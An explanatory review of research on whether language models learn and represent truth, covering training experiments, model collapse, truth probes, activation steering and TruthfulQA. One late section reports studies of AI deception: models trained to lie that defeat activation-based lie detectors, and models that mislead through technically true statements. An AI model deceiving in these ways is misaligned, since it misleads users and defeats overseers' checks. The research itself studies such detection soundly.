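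Researchers usually measure a model's preference for truth by checking whether it gives the correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this method exaggerates the preference when errors vary. Suppose a problem has twelve possible wrong answers, and a model with no preference for truth simply matches the overall frequencies, giving half of its probability to the correct answer and half to errors. Each wrong answer gets about 4 per cent, so the correct answer wins every comparison and the model appears to have a perfect preference for truth.

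Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong answer)

A model that matches frequencies scores 50 per cent on this measure, however many wrong answers there are. Against random errors, the model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 per cent. It had won 87.4 per cent of the ordinary pairwise comparisons, which made its advantage over chance look about four times as large. Smaller models scored below 50 per cent, partly because they assigned some probability to wrong answers that were not in their training data.

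When the wrong answers followed a consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model favoured the correct answer 48.8 per cent of the time. This was just below half because the wrong answers were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only answers of equal length, the figure was 49.3 per cent, so the model had no preference for the truth.

Krestnikov originally explained this contrast in terms of compression. A model that predicts well has in effect found a short description of its training text. Correct solutions all follow from a few rules, but the model has to store random errors one by one, so the truth should be easier to learn. But a consistent false rule is as short as the true one, which would explain why the model doesn't reject it.

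Two experiments seemed to confirm this until Krestnikov rescored them. In the first, the errors came from several false rules at once. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent, but the share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 per cent. In the second, Krestnikov lengthened a single false rule by adding more arbitrary numbers for the model to memorize, which should have strengthened the model's preference for the truth if compression were the cause. The 86-million-parameter model's preference did grow, from 56 to 72 per cent, when measured against only the wrong answer in the training text, but not when measured against all the wrong answers the rule could have produced. Krestnikov withdrew the claim to have measured compression at work and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

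Models do seem to favour the correct answer less when the errors are predictable. Krestnikov trained larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, on errors that varied from problem to problem. When the models could not learn which error went with which problem, the correct answer's share was about 55 per cent. When a single digit in the problem revealed the error, the share fell to about 44 per cent. Even then, the correct answer remained more probable than the specific error the digit indicated, and the share may have been lower partly because these models were worse at arithmetic.

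The model also favored false answers more often when a consistent false rule produced more of the solutions. When the rule produced 60 per cent of them, the model favored the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs, and when it produced 80 per cent, the model did so in 90 per cent of pairs. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct answer 36 per cent of the probability, compared with the 20 per cent it would have given by matching the frequencies.

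Scattered errors make the pairwise score exaggerate a model's preference, but they also help in practice. A user normally sees one answer, often the most probable one. Scattered errors split the probability between them, so the correct answer can be the most probable even in a model that only matches frequencies. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 53 per cent right, compared with 36 per cent for those trained with a consistent false rule.

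It is unclear how much of this applies to the models people use, which are far larger and learn mostly from ordinary prose. Krestnikov tested a consistent falsehood on Wikipedia text by replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Small models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the original. But real falsehoods are seldom so consistent with everything else people read. Someone who believes that Istanbul is Turkey's capital, for example, will eventually come across an embassy in Ankara. And in one of Krestnikov's own experiments, the correct answer received 56 per cent of the probability even though the false rule was consistent. That rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

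The training half of the modal limit was therefore too strong. Text contains clues to truth, models can learn them, and training can favor the truth over errors that are inconsistent with one another. The narrower claim that still holds is that next-token training does not favor truth as such, so it can fail to filter out a falsehood that is consistent and common enough.

### The forecast of drift

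Sobieszek and Price also predicted, in what they called the modal drift hypothesis, that language models' plausible errors would slip into journalism and reference works because readers are bad at noticing plausible substitutions. In a study they cited, more than half of the participants answered "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although most knew it was Noah. As these errors spread, people's sense of what is true would become less reliable. If developers did not fix the models' problems with truth, later models would learn from texts containing these errors and drift further from fact with each generation.

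Researchers who train models on the output of earlier models have since often found "model collapse", in which rare content disappears first and the output becomes more uniform. Keisha, Wu and colleagues came closest to testing the forecast in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (2025). They repeatedly retrained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on text that was 25, 50 or 100 per cent machine-written, and asked each generation factual questions from five school subjects. Accuracy fell while the answers stayed fluent and well formed. On one question about ancient Indian religion, the model trained on half machine-written text gave the correct answer with 88 per cent confidence in the fourth generation, but a wrong, plausible answer with 98 per cent confidence by the eleventh. The decline started early with 100 per cent machine-written text and much later with 25 per cent.

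Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, invented a world of 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, so that no model could know the facts in advance. In every generation, Le trained a small model on a mixture of fresh text about the world and text written by the previous model. With only fresh text, the models named the right city for about 55 per cent of the people. With 30 per cent fresh text the figure was 19 per cent, and with 10 per cent it was 11 per cent.

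These models started each generation from the same original parameters. When each model instead started from the previous one, 30 per cent fresh text was enough to reach 65 per cent accuracy. But when 40 per cent of the people moved between generations, accuracy fell to 28 per cent, and 21 per cent of the answers named a city where the person used to live. Copying can therefore damage a model's knowledge even when the copies are accurate, because facts change.

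In both studies, each generation's training text replaced the previous generation's instead of adding to it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is unrealistic, because earlier text stays on the internet after a model is trained. In theory, average prediction error grows without limit when machine-written text replaces all the earlier text. If the earlier text is kept, the error stays bounded in the cases researchers have studied, even as the human-written share shrinks towards zero. In one of Le's experiments, a simple word-counting model trained on its own output lost four-fifths of its rare words in twelve generations, but lost none when Le kept all the earlier text.

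Schaeffer and colleagues also found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the disagreement. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent machine-written data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. That would be a serious problem, but it doesn't mean that each generation is worse than the last. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting takes a long time in simple statistical models with many samples.

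These replies are convincing against the idea that models will become useless, but less convincing against drift. The results on accumulation concern average prediction error, which could stay low while a model loses obscure facts such as Prescott's birthplace. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear and say nobody knows how much. Keeping old text also doesn't update facts that have changed.

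Accumulation also does not guarantee that people will keep producing fresh text. Le modelled a population in which each person can either find out a fact, which takes effort, or ask a language model, which takes none. The next language model learns from what they all write. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it out takes effort equivalent to 0.3, people who find out gain 0.7. People who ask gain an average equal to the model's accuracy, so more people switch to asking until accuracy falls to 70 per cent. By then, they are no better off than if the model did not exist. If checking the model's answers takes effort equivalent to only 0.05, accuracy settles at about 93 per cent instead. Le's analysis makes part of the modal drift hypothesis precise and suggests that easy checking could prevent much of the harm, but Le has not tested this with real people.

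So far, models have not drifted further from fact with each generation. The leading models of 2026 answer factual questions far more accurately than GPT-3 did, although the web now contains much more machine-written text. This does not quite refute Sobieszek and Price, because their forecast applied only if developers left the problem alone, and developers have worked hard on it. Their prediction about readers is still untested, since research on model collapse measures losses in the models and does not examine what people come to believe.

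## Whether models represent truth internally

If training rewards a model, even slightly, for telling reliable from unreliable text, the models people use may have some internal record of whether a statement is true. In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan had argued that the internal mechanisms of a model with only next-token training "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts, though he accepted that such a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

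If he was right, a classifier using only a model's activations should fail to sort true statements from false ones, unless it relies on something that merely correlates with truth, such as likely wording. Sobieszek and Price's view that models learn only what is plausible implies the same.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, replied that Shanahan had confused a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about returns, but she still forms beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help her make money. In the same way, tracking what is true might help a model predict the next word. But philosophers have also described environments in which an agent gains nothing by learning about its surroundings, and predicting text could be like that. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that whether models have beliefs is largely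 an empirical question.

### How to find a truth direction

Researchers usually find a truth direction by fitting weights to a model's activations on statements labelled true or false. They take the activations at the last word or full stop of each statement, because most models process text from left to right and the activations at an earlier word cannot reflect what comes later. They usually try several layers, because the early layers mostly process wording and the last ones mostly select the next token.

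A simpler method needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations for true and false statements separately, then subtract the false average from the true one. The result points from "false" towards "true", and researchers use its numbers in place of the fitted weights in the weighted sum that scores a new statement.

A probe trained only on sentences about cities may have learned something specific to those sentences, so the important test uses statements on a new topic or in a new form.

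### Classifiers and negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, expected a model to represent internally whether a statement is false because this would help it predict the next words. For example, after a false sentence such as "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer will often go on to say that this is an old misconception.

For the 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, so that hydrogen might get the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's internal activations, with five topics for training and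 the sixth for testing. Using activations from the best layer, the network classified 71 per cent of statements correctly for OPT-6.7b, a base model from Meta, and 83 per cent for Llama-2-7B, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With Llama-2, accuracy ranged from 69 per cent on chemical elements to 92 per cent on cities.

Several controls support the result. When Azaria and Mitchell trained the same kind of classifier on representations from BERT, it reached only 54 per cent accuracy, so the wording of the sentences revealed little about whether they were true. When they shuffled the labels, the classifier could fit only 62.5 per cent of its own training examples, compared with 86.4 per cent for the real labels, so it wasn't simply memorizing. The classifier's judgments also differed from the probabilities OPT assigned to sentences. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" nearly 18,000 times the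 probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because shorter sentences are more probable. The classifier gave the first a 3 per cent chance of being true and the second 62 per cent.

The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT had written. It classified at most 64 per cent correctly and labelled about 70 per cent true, though fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was labelling anything plausible as true. Raising the threshold for "true" improved the best accuracy to 71 per cent. Despite the paper's title, none of this involved lying, because the model was either processing other people's sentences or making ordinary mistakes.

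Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger LLaMA model and got similar results. They then negated the statements. A classifier that detects truth should label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" false as reliably as it labels "The earth orbits the sun" true. On negated science facts, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, depending on the layer, which is worse than guessing. After they added the original science facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

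Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, offered the explanation that a model might represent both truth and something like close association. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated whether a sentence says Paris is in France or denies it. In the table below, two made-up activations stand for these two features, and the last two columns show scores from difference-of-means probes, where a positive score means "true".

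| Statement | Truth | Association | Probe fitted to the first two statements | Probe fitted to all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −2 | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

The first probe relies mainly on association, so it labels both negated statements incorrectly. In the second, the association feature cancels out and only the truth feature is left. *Truth is universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed a similar structure, a two-dimensional space in which one direction separates true from false in every sentence and the other reverses when the sentence is negated.

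On this account, a model can represent truth even when a probe fitted only to affirmative sentences fails. Results also depend on which layer is probed. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on the simplest facts are nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they label nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same simple facts also work on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann had looked only at the last layer and two others near the end, which may partly explain why adding negated examples helped them so little.

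### Searching without labels

A classifier trained on labels can learn only from questions that people can already answer, and it may learn what the labellers believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace labels with a logical constraint. They reasoned that a model that represents truth should represent "yes" and "no" answers to the same question as having opposite truth values, and that few other features should behave this way.

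Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a set of questions and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). It records the activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from the first group and the average "No" activations from the second, so that the probe cannot just read off the last word. Finally, it fits a probe that turns each set of activations into a probability p of being true, by minimizing:

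loss = (p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

For the question "Is Ankara the capital of Turkey?", if the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2², or 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25, and if it gives both 0.9, the loss is 1.45. To get a single answer, the method averages 0.9 and 1 − 0.2. The result is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". But a probe that gives "Yes" 0.2 and "No" 0.9 also has a loss of 0.05, so the method can sort answers into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues labelled the groups whichever way gave the higher accuracy, so accuracy could not fall below 50 per cent.

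They tested six models on ten collections of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the collections, the method averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports a test in which the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent when it answered directly. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model's activations went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, so the activations still contained right answers that the model had stopped giving. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this result rests largely on one system.

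The study is weaker evidence about next-token prediction than about language models in general, because only one of its six models, GPT-J, was of the same left-to-right type as GPT-3. On GPT-J, the method scored 61.7 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent for direct answers. Many of the questions were also about whether a film review was positive or which topic a passage covered, not whether a claim about the world was true.

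When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA with plain facts and their negations, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction step should have prevented.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a country, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero, so a probe that has nothing to do with truth can get a perfect score.

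The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that fitting will find them. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Two simpler label-free methods sorted the reviews by the added word and did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad. Contrast-consistent search gave results that varied with its random starting values, and in many runs it sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

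In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The methods then recovered Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Plots of the activations still showed a separation between good and bad reviews, but it was less prominent.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the search method than against the idea that models represent truth. But Alice's opinion is a serious difficulty for any method that relies on consistency. A model that predicts text needs to keep track of what the people in it believe, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann make a related point that, for any statement, the probability that it is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't add up to 1, so requiring the two to add up to 1 cannot single out truth.

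*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes normalizing groups of similar examples separately to remove distracting features like the word "Banana". This can help with a stray word, but it does not determine whose beliefs the search has found.

### True statements and likely ones

A critic who thinks models learn only plausibility can accept that probes work but say that they detect plausibility rather than truth. "Paris is in France," for example, is both true and very likely to appear in text.

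Marks and Tegmark tested whether three sizes of Llama-2 represent truth internally. They used simple statements that the models were very likely to get right, about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and which of two numbers is larger. Negation helped them separate truth from likelihood. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2 gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a sentence's truth and its probability was 0.95 for affirmative statements about Spanish words and −0.89 for the negated versions.

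They also trained probes to detect likely text, using 10,000 pieces of text that stated no facts and ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. These probes accurately distinguished true from false affirmative sentences about Spanish words, but they did worse than chance on some other sets, especially those where likely sentences tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better. This is good evidence that the models' activations contain information about truth beyond plausibility.

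Probes also transferred between nearly unrelated topics. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish vocabulary.

The results depended heavily on model size. In the smallest model, number statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty", which on its own might have seemed to support Shanahan's view. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds of statement separated along the same direction.

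Marks and Tegmark did not rule out that their probes were detecting what people commonly believe. Levinstein and Herrmann had listed many properties that nearly coincide with truth in a set of labelled statements, including "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers can't easily separate all of these from truth, because they need statements that everyone can label with confidence, and such statements are usually common knowledge.

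### Changing what a model says

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see how the model's output changes.

Marks and Tegmark first looked for where to intervene. They prompted a model to classify the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as true or false, and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. The model's answer depended mostly on three groups of activations: at the city's name, at the end of the sentence and just before the answer. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the group at the end of the sentence encoded whether the statement was true.

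They then added the truth direction to these activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracted it for true ones. For false statements, they measured the effect as:

effect = (shifted − false) / (true − false)

Each term is the probability the model gives to answering "TRUE" minus the probability it gives to "FALSE", averaged over the statements. Suppose a model favors "TRUE" by 0.6 for true statements and "FALSE" by 0.6 for false ones, a gap of 1.2. If the shift makes the model favor "TRUE" by 0.42 for the false statements, it has closed 1.02 of that gap, and the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 would mean the model treats false statements exactly like true ones.

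In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations was tested on statements about a different topic. Its effect was 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. A direction from a fitted classifier had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, even though the two kinds of probe sorted the statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the model relies on the direction the probe found. The difference between the two methods was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model.

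The direction found from likely and unlikely text, using averages, complicates this interpretation. It was bad at telling true from false, but it also had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true statements about Spanish words are also the likely ones. If so, the test cannot fully separate truth from likelihood either, and the case that models represent truth depends more on the classification results. The model was also prompted for a verdict, so the test provides little evidence about whether models use the direction in ordinary writing.

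Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, shifted activations while a model answered questions in its own words. They worked with TruthfulQA, where the popular answer is often wrong. They trained a separate probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information from one token to another. In LLaMA-7B, the best head could distinguish true from false answers 83.3 per cent of the time, but many heads were no better than chance. As the model wrote each token, they changed the output h of the best heads to:

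h + ασθ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is how much activations normally vary along it, and α sets the size of the shift. The intervention raised Alpaca's share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. It needed only a few hundred labelled examples and also improved results on three other benchmarks, though by less.

A fixed push can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so any correct facts that appear must already have been in the model. But some of the gain may have come from caution, so the figures don't show that the model gave twice as many correct answers. "I have no comment" counts as truthful on this benchmark, and Li and colleagues found that stronger pushes made the model more truthful but less helpful.

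Li and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy on LLaMA-7B was 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. They took this as a sign that the model had information it was not using. The gap probably exaggerates the hidden knowledge, because a probe can be right about half the time by guessing, while a model writing its own answers cannot. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that truth directions only track popular belief, because pushing a model towards what most people think should make its answers to questions about common misconceptions worse.

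### Newer models and harder tests

By 2025, researchers mostly accepted that probes could separate simple true statements from simple false ones, and were asking how far this extended. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about negation and proposed that success depends more on the model than on the type of probe. It set out to test this on models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, with and without post-training. The change Marks and Tegmark saw with model size fits this proposal, as does the fact that the same probe can fail at one layer and succeed at another. But the study counted a probe as generalizing if it did better than chance, a standard that a probe could meet and still be useless for catching errors.

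Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argued that existing methods rest on flawed assumptions and proposed a probe with more than two categories. If a model has learned nothing about a small town, a two-way probe must still label every claim about the town true or false, and those labels will look the same as its labels for claims about a city the model knows well, such as Paris.

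Common mistakes are harder for a probe to detect than missing knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), argue that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether it is true. If they are right, a model that has learned the mistake about Istanbul would process it much as it processes a fact, and a probe would not catch it. Krestnikov's results with small models trained on a consistent false rule are consistent with this, since the models showed no preference for the correct answers that a probe could have detected.

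Deliberate lies should be easier to detect, because the model has the right answer and gives a different one. *Did you lie* tested lie detectors on models told to lie and on 13 models trained to give false answers. The researchers checked the trained models' written reasoning for evidence that the models held the true belief. Detectors worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but every detector based on activations or token probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. *Did you lie* concludes that existing detectors cannot support confident claims about when a model is lying.

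One possible reason is that detectors that do well on prompted lies are partly detecting the effects of the instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies because of its training. Another is that the training changed how the models represent the statements. In either case, a direction that works on simple facts may not work on a model that has learned to deceive.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that involves no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead in this way. A person selling a car might do the same when asked about past accidents, by replying truthfully that the car passed its inspection last month.

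### What a probe shows about belief

To decide whether a model has beliefs, Levinstein and Herrmann used three conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern in its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the second condition with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not what the uncle believes, since he invests according to his own predictions. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from activations that the model uses in some other way.

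For simple facts, models clearly meet the first condition. The experiments that shift activations are fairly good evidence for the second, at least when the prompt asks whether something is true. There is less evidence for the third. Beliefs can be false, so when a model has learned a falsehood as a fact, a belief-like pattern should mark it as true, and the model should act on it. Researchers rarely test this, because they choose statements that the model is likely to get right. A probe trained on correct labels is also poorly suited to the test, since it is trained to give the correct label even where the model is mistaken. Cheang and colleagues' finding suggests that errors will be hard to detect with a probe, but it would help to satisfy the third condition, because a model that recalls a well-learned falsehood just as it recalls a fact resembles a person with a false belief.

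Levinstein and Herrmann also expect beliefs to fit together logically. Someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that it is not. Large models do fairly well at this in their middle layers, but smaller models and earlier layers often do not.

A probe's confidence may differ from the model's. Contrast-consistent search trains its probes towards extreme probabilities, however unsure the model may be. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.6 and "No" 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested testing probes on events with known probabilities. For example, a prompt could describe a random draw from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones. A probe that measures degrees of belief should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4.

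Shanahan's claim that the mechanisms of a next-token predictor cannot be sensitive to truth has turned out to be wrong, at least for simple facts. He also claimed that such a model has no notion of truth because it cannot use the concept in anything like the way people do. Someone who holds this second view can accept every probing result and still deny that the model believes anything. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else belief requires, such as the ability to check a statement against the world, which probing can't establish.

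## Whether a model can be asked or trained to tell the truth

A model can contain the right answer and still give a wrong one, so evidence about its activations is not enough to predict how truthful its answers will be. Sobieszek and Price thought that no prompt could reliably get a language model to tell the truth.

### Asking for the truth

Sobieszek and Price argued that "true" refers to whatever world a passage describes. If so, beginning a prompt with "Answer the question truthfully" only favors text that is consistent with some world, and nothing the user types can specify the actual one. A person, by contrast, would take the instruction to mean "in accordance with the actual world".

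Sobieszek and Price also described a priming limit, meaning that a user gets an answer from a base model only by writing a prompt that makes the answer a likely continuation. Some failures are easy to fix, such as the ambiguity in "When was Bernoulli born?", which could refer to several mathematicians until the user adds a first name. They thought that other failures had no fix. A model trained in 2020 has learned nothing about the 2022 Winter Olympics that a prompt could bring out. GPT-3 also could not answer as itself, because nobody had written about GPT-3 when OpenAI collected its training text. A user could describe GPT-3 in the prompt, but in Sobieszek and Price's view this would create only an illusion of the model talking about itself.

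They objected to training only on factual writing partly because, they argued, the model would still learn what kinds of things happen rather than which particular things happened. It would stop describing fantastical events but still give wrong birthplaces, which are harder to notice.

The argument about "truthfully" questionably assumes that a prompt must refer to the actual world to favor text about it. A prompt laid out like an encyclopedia entry makes encyclopedia-like continuations more likely, however the model processes the word "true", and encyclopedias are mostly accurate. Experiments are needed to measure how much this helps.

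### A test built from misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provided the strongest early evidence for the pessimists. Its 817 questions cover common misconceptions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3 made the kind of mistake the modal limit predicts. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, it answered that coughing can help. When asked what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's fiction.

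The researchers graded each answer for truth and for informativeness, and "I have no comment" counted as true but uninformative. The best model gave true answers to 58 per cent of the questions. One person with internet access, who answered 250 of the questions, gave true answers to 94 per cent of them, so the human figure is rough.

The best model was GPT-3 with a prompt in which a Professor Smith is told to treat each question as being about the real world, avoid common myths, and reply "I have no comment" unless certain. This is close to a direct test of whether a model can be asked to tell the truth. The table gives the percentage of each kind of answer.

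| GPT-3 version | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0 | 14.2 | 58.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 19.3 | 67.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 19.3 | 76.2 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 18.2 | 79.4 |
| 175 billion, professor prompt | 58.1 | 21.4 | 41.9 |

The prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers, but the share that were both true and informative rose by only about three points, so most of the improvement came from uninformative answers. The prompt made GPT-3 more cautious, which roughly halved the number of misleading answers, but it brought out very little extra knowledge. On this evidence, Sobieszek and Price were largely right about GPT-3.

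More surprisingly, larger models did worse, partly because small models gave evasive or irrelevant answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 began by explaining what a mirror is, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasion is impossible, and no model did clearly better than guessing.

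Lin and colleagues deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3. They tested many questions on the largest version and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. GPT-3's average truth score was 0.28 on the untested questions and 0.21 overall, so the filtering explains only a small part of its poor result.

### Why imitation predicts the result

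GPT-3 gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812, when the correct answer is 152,643. Nothing in its training text favors that particular mistake, so a model that predicts text better should make such mistakes less often. But people often write "seven years of bad luck" after mentioning a broken mirror, so a better predictor will give that phrase a higher probability, just as the model in the earlier example learned to output "Istanbul" as often as its sources did. Lin and colleagues called errors of this second kind imitative falsehoods and expected them to increase with model size.

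Two tests gave good evidence that the models were repeating misconceptions, not just struggling with odd phrasing. In the first, the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these new questions. In the second, they paraphrased the original questions, which made little difference to the scores.

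This doesn't mean that language models can never be truthful, and Lin and colleagues didn't think it did. They concluded that training a model further with a goal other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make it truthful than making it larger.

### Truthfulness as a design goal

A month later, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) treated truthfulness as something developers could aim for and regulators could require. Since no system can avoid every error, it proposed a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false.

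They preferred truthfulness to honesty as a target because an evaluator can check a statement against the world without knowing what the model believes. They also saw a loophole in rewarding honesty. If training rewards false statements, it could produce a system that represents those falsehoods as true and so passes every honesty check.

Evans and colleagues listed several ways to make models more truthful: better prompts, further training on small sets of truthful answers, giving more weight to textbooks and academic papers, labelling texts for accuracy, retrieving facts from trusted sources, and rewarding answers that careful human evaluators judge to be true. They expected larger models to develop a better implicit grasp of evidence and proof, which prompts or further training could draw on, while Sobieszek and Price, writing a few months later, expected the opposite.

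Evans and colleagues doubted that a model trained this way would stay truthful on unfamiliar topics, or that people could judge claims they could not come up with themselves. They also warned that training a model to win clicks or sales could teach it falsehoods selected for their appeal.

### What further training changed

The AI company Anthropic soon trained a model to behave as though a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present. In an update to their paper, Lin and colleagues reported that with this training, the largest versions improved with size on the multiple-choice questions, while without it the model's scores fell with size, as earlier models' had. DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for scientific sources, also improved with size. That result counts against Sobieszek and Price's doubts about curated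 data, although Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on human ratings. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on the benchmark about twice as often as GPT-3.

Even with these gains, models looked far from matching people. Lin and colleagues calculated that if InstructGPT kept improving with size at the same rate, a version with 10^20 parameters would score only 48 per cent on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 95 per cent for people. They cautioned that real progress would probably be faster, and it was. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025), by the benchmark's creators, concludes that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a revised version.

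*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* also reported that recent base models no longer get worse with size. One possible reason is that larger models are better at recognizing when a question calls for a careful answer. But base models scored well below chatbots of similar general ability, so post-training was adding something, which the paper calls a "truthful orientation", as distinct from background knowledge.

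Post-training can make a model more truthful without teaching it any new facts. Suppose a base model treats a question about mirrors as 70 per cent likely to come from casual chat, where 60 per cent of replies repeat a superstition about them, and 30 per cent likely to come from a reference work, where 5 per cent do. The chance of a superstitious answer is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5 per cent. If training on careful answers changes only the probabilities of the two sources, to 5 and 95 per cent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent.

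This would explain why Joshi and colleagues could make a model more truthful about some misconceptions by training it on others, and why Li and colleagues could make a model more truthful by shifting its activations by a fixed amount. It also implies that changing the weights will not remove a mistake that reference works repeat as often as casual chat does.

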